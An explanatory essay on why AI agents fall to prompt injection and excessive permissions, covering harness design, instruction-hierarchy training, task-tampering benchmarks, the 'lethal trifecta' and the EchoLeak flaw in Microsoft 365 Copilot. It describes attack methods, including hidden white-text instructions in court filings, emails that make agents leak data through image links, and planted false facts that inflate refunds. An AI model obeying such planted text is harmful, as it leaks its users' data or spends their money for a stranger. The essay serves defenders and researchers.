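# Prompt injection and excessive permissions in AI agents: why provider policies and monitoring do not eliminate them

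## What is an AI agent made of, and who controls each part?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software, which can act on the model's output and feed the results back into the model. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, but the added software can let it search a mailbox, edit files, fill in a web form or approve an invoice. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the models and sell access to them, and many other organisations build them into their own products.

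Agents have security problems that a plain chatbot has only in mild form. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. An agent may also hold passwords or permissions that its task does not require. It may do damage during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. The harm depends heavily on the software and accounts around the model, and the company that trained the model usually controls only some of them.

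The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working definition in its June 2026 issue brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. This covers assistants that connect to outside services, as well as agents that browse the web or write code. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by the loop in which they work. An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done or it needs a person's input.

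### One request through an email assistant

In his ongoing blog series *Prompt injection*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a personal assistant that can search, read and write its owner's email. The owner asks it to find the latest message with a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to a partner.

Before the model receives this request, a program called the harness assembles a longer input around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an email assistant needs much the same ingredients. The input is a list containing the developer's standing instructions, a definition of every tool (its name, what it does and what arguments it takes), some notes on the agent's surroundings and finally the user's message. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From most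 weight to least, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. These labels guide the model but do not enforce that order.

The model now produces either a final answer or a tool call. Here it produces a tool call, a small structured request that names the search tool and gives "itinerary" as the search term. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works* in Anthropic's developer documentation. The harness has to extract the arguments from the request and run the search.

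To do that, it needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets software act on an account. The owner granted one when connecting the mailbox. The harness presents the token, and the mail service checks whether it is valid and what it permits. The service cannot check why the search is being run or whose instruction led to it. The model does not need to see the token. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, credentials stay in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs.

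The mail service returns some messages, and the harness adds their text to the input and queries the model again. Bolin notes that in Codex, the new input starts with an exact copy of the old one, followed by the tool call and its output. Anthropic's interface works similarly, and the application sends tool results back inside a message that has the user's role, in a block that marks them as results. So words written by an airline, a colleague or a stranger are now in the same input as the developer's instructions and the owner's request.

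The model then emits a second call, to the sending tool, with the partner's address and the flight number as arguments. The harness sends the email with the same stored token and reports success to the model. The model then writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

A harder job can take hundreds of tool calls. Each call adds to the input, and when the input gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list representing the conversation so far. A message the agent read at the second step can therefore still be present at the fortieth. Some agents also keep memory between sessions, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that planted text can stay there and resurface long after its source is gone.

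### Who controls which layer

Deployers are the organisations that build a model into an application. Most of them reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send inputs to the provider's servers and receive outputs. Tools often come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through this protocol. For the email assistant, control and visibility are divided roughly as follows.

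| Layer | In the email assistant | Who controls it | What the model's provider sees through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text and tool calls | Provider | Its full input and output |
| Harness | Assembles the input, runs tool calls, asks for approval | Deployer, or a company that supplies the harness | The input that arrives, not the code behind it |
| Tools | Search, read, send | Deployer, or the third party that runs an MCP server | Each tool's definition and the result that comes back |
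| Credentials | The mailbox token | User grants it, deployer stores it, mail service enforces its limits | Nothing, unless the deployer passes it on |
| Data | The mailbox | User, though anyone with the address can add to it | Only what the harness puts in the input |
| Network | The addresses the software can reach | Deployer, or the user's employer | Nothing, except for tools that the provider runs itself |

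The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility along similar lines, among five parties. Model developers (the providers) should anticipate how others will use their models, and they still have work to do on defending them against injection. Deployers can isolate the agent's environment, restrict its access, check its inputs and outputs, and keep logs. Companies that supply tools and harnesses are a separate group, and so are third parties whose shops and websites an agent visits, who may be able to detect how much authority the agent has. Users decide what to use the agent for and what to permit. The Forum says the potential damage from a failure "scales directly" with the trust and permissions they grant.

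The Forum's members are providers, so a scheme that assigns so much of the work to others suits them, but the way these systems are built does support it. When a deployer's email assistant uses a Claude model, Anthropic's servers receive the definition of the search tool and whatever result the deployer's code returned, but not the code itself. Anthropic could not tell from these if the tool also copied every message to another server. The traffic also doesn't show what the mailbox token gives access to, unless the deployer mentions it, or whether the harness asks the owner before sending anything. A provider that objected to any of this could retrain the model, refuse the request or close the account, but it could not reduce the token's permissions.

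Deployers also have blind spots, because tools may operate outside the boundary of the deployer's monitoring, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterpart agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The division of control between provider and deployer also varies by product. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers and handles the results itself. But it says the vast majority of tool traffic involves tools that customers define and run. When a provider sells a finished agent, it also writes the harness, so it can control much more. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, for instance, tool calls pass through software that enforces rules on files and network access.

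A provider's control is limited even when it supplies the harness. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections available to a command, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies; tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. The Codex harness also works with any compatible endpoint, so the company that wrote the harness need not be the one running the model. Anthropic found that requests from Cowork could not be distinguished on its servers from those of any other API customer, so a check that depended on where a request came from had to run alongside the agent on the user's machine.

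*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) generalizes this point, stating that a control that inspects only one layer cannot detect an attack that leaves no trace in that layer. This is nearly true by definition, but it matters in practice because a filter on the text reaching the model cannot detect that the assistant's token gives access to every mailbox in the company.

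Providers have some influence beyond the model itself. A usage policy is the provider's contractual rules on what customers may do with its models, and it binds only those who agreed to it. Activity monitoring is the provider's review of traffic and accounts for misuse, by software or people. An in-line check is an automatic test that can stop an input or a tool call before it takes effect. A provider can run one on its servers, and a deployer can build one into the harness.

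Users can limit what an agent does through its settings. In Anthropic's own apps, they can mark each action as always allowed, blocked or subject to approval, so that an assistant can read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation.

### Three failures, alone and together

Prompt injection, excessive permissions and unprompted harm are separate problems. They often occur in the same incident, but each can occur without the others.

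Prompt injection by itself can be almost harmless. In Willison's example, an injected instruction makes a translation app talk like a pirate. The app holds no private data and has no tools, so the attacker can only change the text it produces.

Excessive permissions are present from the day someone sets up the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors mention an email assistant with write access to any inbox, and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Neither has hurt anyone yet, but the excess access matters once something goes wrong, whatever the cause.

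The same agencies give a hypothetical example of unintended harm that involves no attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they cause reboots. An agent that manages servers may well need control over updates.

These problems are worse in combination. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The audit log records these as the actions of a trusted agent. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using legitimate authority they lack themselves. If the agent had held only the access it needed at that moment,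 the attacker would have gained far less.

In another of the scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The guidance classifies this under "behaviour risks", but the model behaved normally by following the request. The faults are that the insider had no authority to make the request and that the agent had far more access than patching required.

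Anthropic sorts security risks by whether they start with a user who misuses the agent, a model that misbehaves, or an external attacker. Permissions set the blast radius, Anthropic's term for how much damage any of these could do, so excessive permissions are not listed as a separate starting point. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that an injected instruction that achieves little against a tightly confined agent could leak data or alter systems if the agent had wide access to files and stored credentials.

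The distinction helps determine who has to fix each problem. Training a model to resist planted text does not change the mailbox token's permissions. Even with a narrower token, an agent can still delete the wrong message among those it is allowed to delete.

### Injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its own safety rules. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguished the two in a March 2024 post. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection, by his definition, attacks an application built on top of a model and depends on the application joining trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from somewhere else. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste visitors' input into database commands.

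A jailbreaker is a user who wants the model to produce something it would normally refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attack arrives in material the agent reads. The user is then the victim, and the attacker may be someone who only sent an email.

In practice, people use these terms less consistently. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the security vendor Pillar Security, notes that two standard references, the OWASP Top 10 for language models and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The meaning of "direct" injection also varies. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term for a user typing malicious content to override the system's instructions, which is hard to distinguish from jailbreaking. Anthropic uses it for a user innocently pasting in instructions that an attacker supplied.

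Prompt injection and jailbreaking also overlap in technique. Many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the developer's instructions, where an injection can override them. Methods devised for jailbreaking can also break defences against injection.

Willison insists on the difference for a practical reason. A company may buy a product that promises to detect prompt injection but was trained on jailbreaks. It might well catch a user trying to get a napalm recipe, but it could let through an email asking the assistant to look up the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address, since the assistant's owner might word a routine request the same way.

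## Why does a model obey instructions hidden in what it reads?

A human assistant who received an email from a stranger asking for the latest sales figures would know that the request had not come from the boss. A language model can fail to tell the difference because its instructions and the material it reads arrive in the same form.

Software converts the model's entire input, including tool results, into one sequence of tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats. It produces tool calls in the same way. The role labels on each message are also tokens in this sequence. They mark where a tool result starts and stops, but the words inside it still affect the calculation of what follows.

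Providers also train their models to follow instructions written in ordinary language. An assistant would be useless without this training, but as a result the model may follow any sentence phrased as an instruction, no matter who wrote it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside asked it to translate a passage from English to French, but the passage contained an order to write something else. GPT-3 followed that order, even when Goodside's prompt included a warning that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and traced it to developers joining their own text with users' text in a single string.

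Websites had the same weakness for years. A carelessly written website pastes whatever name a visitor types into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command of their own can make the database treat the name as finished and run the rest. Parameterised queries fix this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a name.

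Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had two such fields, and that injections in the data field still worked. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separate fields looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current design of language models.

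In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating prompt injection as a form of SQL injection. Its article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. As in SQL injection, data ends up working as an instruction. But a database engine already handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers could fix SQL injection by enforcing that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

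On this view, the usual defences are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. Developers can filter out suspicious text, mark outside material as data, or train the model to give instructions priority over that material. David C expects these defences to make attacks harder, but thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

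This is not a proof, because a model that predicts the next token could in principle learn never to follow instructions in text labelled as data. But developers have no way to guarantee that it has. A parameterised query is safe for every possible input because of how the database engine works, whereas developers can test a model's learned behaviour only on the inputs they think to try.

David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy that is "inherently confusable". Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they should assume that some attacks will work and limit what those attacks can achieve. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. The NCSC is worried partly because of the history of SQL injection, which had been publicly known since the 1990s. Attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases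 had become a core part of many websites. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software.

### How planted text reaches the model

In Goodside's experiments, the person typing was also the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text and waits for someone else's assistant to retrieve it.

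"Not What You've Signed Up For" demonstrated indirect prompt injection on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in the browser, and instructions on that page affected its answers even when they were invisible to the user. The paper compares giving retrieved text to a model with running untrusted code.

Agents now take in outside text by many routes:

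- **Web pages and social media posts.** An attacker can use ordinary search-engine tricks to make a page more likely to come up.
- **Emails.** These need no search, since the attacker delivers them straight to the inbox that the assistant reads.
- **Documents and code.** Shared files, product documentation and public code repositories can all carry instructions, and so can images if the model accepts them.
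- **Tool output.** Search results, database records and replies from other services can include text that outsiders wrote. The descriptions of the tools are a further risk when a stranger supplies the tool.
- **Stored memory.** Greshake and colleagues had already raised the risk of planted text persisting here in 2023.
- **Pasted text.** A user may copy a passage from a website without noticing what else is in it.

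People may not be able to see the instructions. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, lists white text on a white background, tiny fonts, document metadata and invisible characters among the ways to hide them.

In 2026, several people tried to manipulate courts' AI tools with instructions in white text, without success. In May, a labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará fined two lawyers about $16,000 over a hidden line in a petition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the line told any AI to deal with the petition superficially and not challenge its documents. The court's AI tool, Galileu, flagged it. The trick would have gained nothing, because the other side never answered the claim and the lawyers' client won by default.

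The court treated the line as an attempt to influence its software. But *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), a newsletter from the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, describes it as an attempt to make any AI tool used in the case draft a weak defence, which would make the opposing lawyers the more obvious target. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) records another case, in Bahia in July, where Galileu again detected the injected text.

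In Connecticut, a man representing himself against a healthcare company hid tiny white text in his filings, instructing any AI model to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake. Court staff noticed odd white space, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The text could not affect a ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's explanation that the filer hides a command so that the system treats it as though its operator had given it.

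The plaintiff hid more messages in later filings even after the judge warned him. When the judge questioned him, he called the instructions an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages a joke. In August the judge required him to file on paper from then on. Tiny white text disappears when printed, though the plaintiff objected that light grey text might survive a scan.

404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When asked about hidden text, it replied that it had noticed the instructions and ignored them. This was a single trial of a crude attack. The ruling is better evidence than the explanation, because a model's account of its own reasoning may not match what produced the answer.

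### Training a model to rank its sources

Providers train their models to resist planted text. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines which instruction takes priority when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's later version, which ranks tool results below system, developer and user messages.

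They define the rule in terms of the set of all responses the model could give. The system message rules out some of them, the developer's instructions rule out more, and then the user's instructions and any in a tool result narrow the set further. If an instruction would leave no acceptable response, the model should ignore it. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

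Taken literally, the rule excludes only planted instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. Suppose the user asks an agent to send a report to Alice, and a planted instruction adds another recipient. The agent could follow both, so the rule doesn't exclude the planted one. To exclude it, a higher-ranked instruction has to establish that the agent should not treat any text in tool results as having authority over what it does.

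To train the ranking into GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks whose results a short program could check. For example, a system message might require every response to include a certain word. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested them and revised them. The researchers rewarded GPT-5-Mini when its response still obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. They also included harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini could not do well by refusing everything.

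Retraining raised the average share of responses that respected the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. In ordinary conversation, the retrained model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

That is a large improvement, but about one in eight of the human attacks still worked. Training makes an unwanted response less likely but not impossible, and an attacker who fails with one email can often send another. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also describes models giving more weight to a user's request than to the system instruction that should override it.

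More training could close the gap if it taught the model to track reliably where text came from, because the model could then resist an attack however it was phrased. If the model learned only what attacks usually look like, it would fail on unfamiliar ones. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for evidence inside the models. They put identical passages of web text under each role label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only from differences that the labels caused.

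They then ran the classifier on text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label. In every model compared, the classifier put the chance that the text was tool output below 20%, and it mostly put the chance that the text was the user's at around 80% or more. The label therefore did not determine how the models registered the text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion of tool text with user text was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

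Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly memorise known attacks. Guo and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, because their model also improved on kinds of attack that were not in its training. But they measured only the model's behaviour, and nobody has published the same classifier test on their retrained model. The model may have learned to track sources better, or just to recognise a wider range of attacks.

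The labels still have an effect, so the harness has to apply them correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that models learn to give more weight to system and user text even from training data not designed to teach this, because the instructions that example responses follow usually appear in those roles. A harness that puts a stranger's text under one of those labels gives that text extra influence.

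### Redirecting a task or tampering with it

Ranking instructions solves only part of the problem because an agent often can't do its job if it ignores everything in a tool result except plain information. The information itself often determines what the agent should do next.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe the situation formally. The user gives the agent a task, T_u. At each step the agent takes an action A, such as a tool call, and gets back an observation O, which is whatever the tool returned. After two steps, the model is working from this history:

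H = (T_u, A_1, O_1, A_2, O_2)

The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on all of H. The attacker wants the agent to carry out a different task, T_m, but cannot change the model, the developer's instructions or T_u. The attacker can change only what a tool returns, perhaps by sending an email that ends up in O_2. This is enough to change the distribution for the model's third action. The attack succeeds if the agent's later actions accomplish T_m.

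Cutting the link between O and the next action would break the agent. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search to learn which file to send, so it must act on the search result. If the same result also asks the agent to send a copy to an outside address, the agent should ignore that part. Both parts would influence its next action, but the user authorised only the first.

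He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack by the tools each requires. In a control-flow attack, the attacker's task (T_m) requires a tool that the user's task (T_u) does not. For example, an agent asked to summarise emails might make a payment. The harness can prevent this by leaving the payment tool out of summarising jobs. In a data-flow attack, the attacker's task needs only the tools that the user's task already uses, but changes what goes into them. An agent asked to summarise a document and publish the result might publish the attacker's words instead. The harness can't withhold the publishing tool without making the job impossible. It could check the content, but it would need a way to determine what the right content was, which is the task the agent was given.

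If a user tells an agent to complete every item on a to-do list that strangers can edit, the strangers can get what they want by adding an item. He and colleagues do not count such cases as attacks, because the user has let the strangers decide what the agent does.

In November 2026, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon published a benchmark made up entirely of attacks on the task an agent is already doing. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) calls this task tampering. It defines planted text as an injection if the text tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, even if it contains no instruction.

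In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user says that the platform's order record determines the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. If the agent pays the higher amount, the attack has worked, even though the agent did its assigned task with the right tool. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reason for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

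The researchers designed 111 cases, had two people review each, and kept 90. The 90 cases cover office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. For each case, the researchers wrote several attacks that aimed at the same harmful result but gave the agent different reasons for it. They wrote 1,343 of these, plus one attack per case that combined several reasons. They ran every attack on five models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5), first with no defence and then with each of seven defences.

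With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows average success rates for attacks that gave a single reason, both without a defence and with a filter that uses a language model to remove suspicious text from tool results.

| What the planted text misstates | Version in the refund case | No defence | With the filter |
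|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Asks for the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A lower refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The system can't process a lower amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | The recorded figure leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
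| The current facts | The authorised total is the higher amount | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter is good at catching text that asks for something, the kind of attack most earlier benchmarks used. It is much worse at catching false statements of fact, which look like the ordinary material an agent has to read. In tests on GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed roughly four-fifths of attacks on the agent's goal, but only about a third or fewer of those that misstated a record or the facts. The gap remained when the researchers reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect.

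Restricting the agent's tool calls helped even less. One defence, Progent, uses a language model to write a policy for which calls the agent may make and with what arguments. Attacks still succeeded 15.4% of the time, and the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. Agents using GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 116 tampered calls, and Progent blocked only 8 of them.

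These figures don't show how often such attacks would work in everyday use. The researchers matched each attack with a task that would lead the agent to the relevant decision, whereas a real attacker would have to hope for such a task. But every request also named the source the agent should rely on, which real users seldom do. The five models were also well behind the strongest available by November 2026. The comparison between types of attack is more informative, because the task and the harmful result stayed the same within each case.

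Zhang and colleagues suggest that a harness should accept an important argument, such as an amount or a recipient, only from a source with the authority to set it. CaMeL, another defence in the benchmark, already tracks where each value came from and requires such arguments to come from trusted fields. It cut the attacks' success rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of their tasks when there was no attack.

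## How do broad permissions turn a hidden instruction into a data leak?

Planted text can change what an agent tries to do, but the Romanian news site Financiarul pointed out in October 2026 that an injected instruction can only make the agent misuse permissions the company has already granted.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, and the staff gave it permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save them. That directory also contained the billing records.

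A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

Hardy could not blame any line of the compiler's code. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when someone added the licence. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for a particular file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

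Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it.

An email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler, because it handles strangers' text while using its owner's token. Programmers cannot reliably prevent that text from affecting how the model uses the token, but capabilities would still limit the damage. If the assistant could write only to the owner's partner, no email could make it write to anyone else.

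### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes rankings of security risks, calls the general problem "excessive agency". Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whether that output results from an attack, a mistake or anything else.

OWASP gives three root causes:

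- **Excessive functionality** means tools that the job does not need. A developer wants an agent to read documents, for example, and picks an extension that can also change and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions** are unneeded rights in the systems behind the tools. A tool for reading a database might log in with an account that can also delete records.
- **Excessive autonomy** means that the agent can take a high-impact action, such as deleting a user's files, without anyone confirming it.

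Fixing one of these can leave the others in place. A developer might remove the delete tool but keep the powerful database account, and another tool using the same account could still delete records. OWASP therefore recommends that the database or mail service itself enforce the limits, so that the limits do not depend on the model's judgement.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming email through a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, which make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by using a plugin that only reads email, by giving the plugin a read-only token, or by making the owner review each draft and press "send". Review depends on the owner noticing a bad draft. With a read-only token, the mail service would refuse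 to send the message even if neither the model nor the owner noticed anything wrong.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Data theft through an agent requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

A hidden instruction can leak data only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted material, and can send data out. Without private data, there is nothing confidential to steal. If the agent reads only trusted material, an outsider has nowhere to plant the instruction. If the agent cannot send data out, it might still follow the instruction and collect every password in the mailbox, but the attacker would receive nothing.

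It can be hard to tell whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An email tool provides the first two, because an inbox holds private messages and strangers can write to it. Any web request can send data out, even one that only loads an image, because the requested address can contain stolen data and whoever runs the server can record it. A link can leak data the same way if the user clicks it.

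According to Willison, vendors usually respond to these leaks by blocking the ways data can leave, because an assistant that could not read private data or outside text would be much less useful. A page of his later posts, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, gives the example of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. The mode limits outgoing requests that could transfer data to an attacker, but planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was meant for people at elevated risk and involved some loss of functionality.

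Developers can also easily leave a gap in an agent's restrictions. Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude's page-fetching tool could visit, but in 2026 Ayush Paul found a gap and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed it.

Willison argues that removing one of the three abilities is the only reliable protection. Some people at Anthropic are more optimistic about automatic checks on an agent's actions. In August 2026, the company published a post with test results for such checks in Claude Code, and Thariq Shihipar, who works there, said it should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

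Even when it works, breaking the combination prevents only data theft. The tampered refunds that Zhang and colleagues tested required only an agent that could make payments, without any secret information or a channel back to the attacker.

### Illustration: one email, three assistants

Suppose an attacker emails the same meeting invitation to the owners of three assistants that run on the same model. The invitation's text appears in both the inbox and the calendar. The first assistant can read today's calendar. The second can read the whole mailbox. The third can read the mailbox and the company's shared files, and can send email.

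Let A be the set of harmful actions that an assistant's tools and credentials make possible. For each action a, p(a) is the probability that the planted text causes it, and L(a) is the loss if it happens. Then:

Expected harm = Σ p(a) × L(a), summed over every action a in A

The sum is correct even if one email causes several actions, as long as their losses add up. The losses below are invented, and every available action has a 1% probability.

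| Action | Loss | Calendar only | Mailbox | Mailbox, files and sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinform the owner about today's meetings | $100 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Misinform the owner about a bill or contract | $5,000 | Not possible | $50 | $50 |
| Send the mailbox's contents to the attacker | $50,000 | Not possible | Not possible | $500 |
| Send shared files to the attacker | $200,000 | Not possible | Not possible | $2,000 |
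| Send a false payment request as the owner | $20,000 | Not possible | Not possible | $200 |
| **Expected harm** | | **$1** | **$51** | **$2,751** |

The first owner might miss a meeting. The second might pay a false bill, but the mailbox stays private. The third owner's mailbox and shared files could leak, and colleagues might act on a message the owner never wrote.

If the provider made the model ten times as resistant, the third assistant's expected harm would fall to about $275, still more than five times that of the mailbox reader with the original model. Removing the sending tool instead would reduce the third assistant's expected harm to $51 without changing the model.

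Assuming equal probabilities probably makes the third assistant look safer than it is. An attacker can choose which action to ask for and would rather get the shared files than cause a missed meeting. The attacker can also send more than one email.

The table also applies only if the second assistant has no way to get data out. The program that displays the assistant's answers could provide a way even if the assistant has no sending tool, and its developer might overlook this.

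### EchoLeak

This happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. Copilot could not send email on its own, but in January 2025 researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), its entry in the database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

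Copilot could draw on emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations, according to the United Nations University (UNU). It could access only what the employee was allowed to access, but heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes that an employee's own data can be sensitive too. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability*, the attack could have leaked anything in the model's input, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

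Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public reports. The attacker's email stayed in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The planted text then led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. The Office program loaded the image automatically, and this request sent the data out. People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot.

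The complete attack got past several safeguards Microsoft had in place: a classifier that checked incoming text for injections, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list that restricted where images could come from.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. Microsoft said it fixed the flaw before it affected any customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but no public evidence contradicts the claim.

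The repair took about five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was very slow for such a flaw, and that the delay was partly due to the time it took to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside content before the model receives it. Organisations can also configure Copilot to ignore external email.

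An audit of Copilot's permissions might not have found anything wrong, because Copilot had the same access as the employee it worked for. That access was excessive only relative to the question being asked, since someone asking about an internal project rarely needs an answer that draws on a stranger's email. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never mixed internal project information with email from strangers. This is plausible, though they did not reproduce the attack or test any defence. Keeping them separate would also make Copilot less useful for projects that involve new outside contacts.

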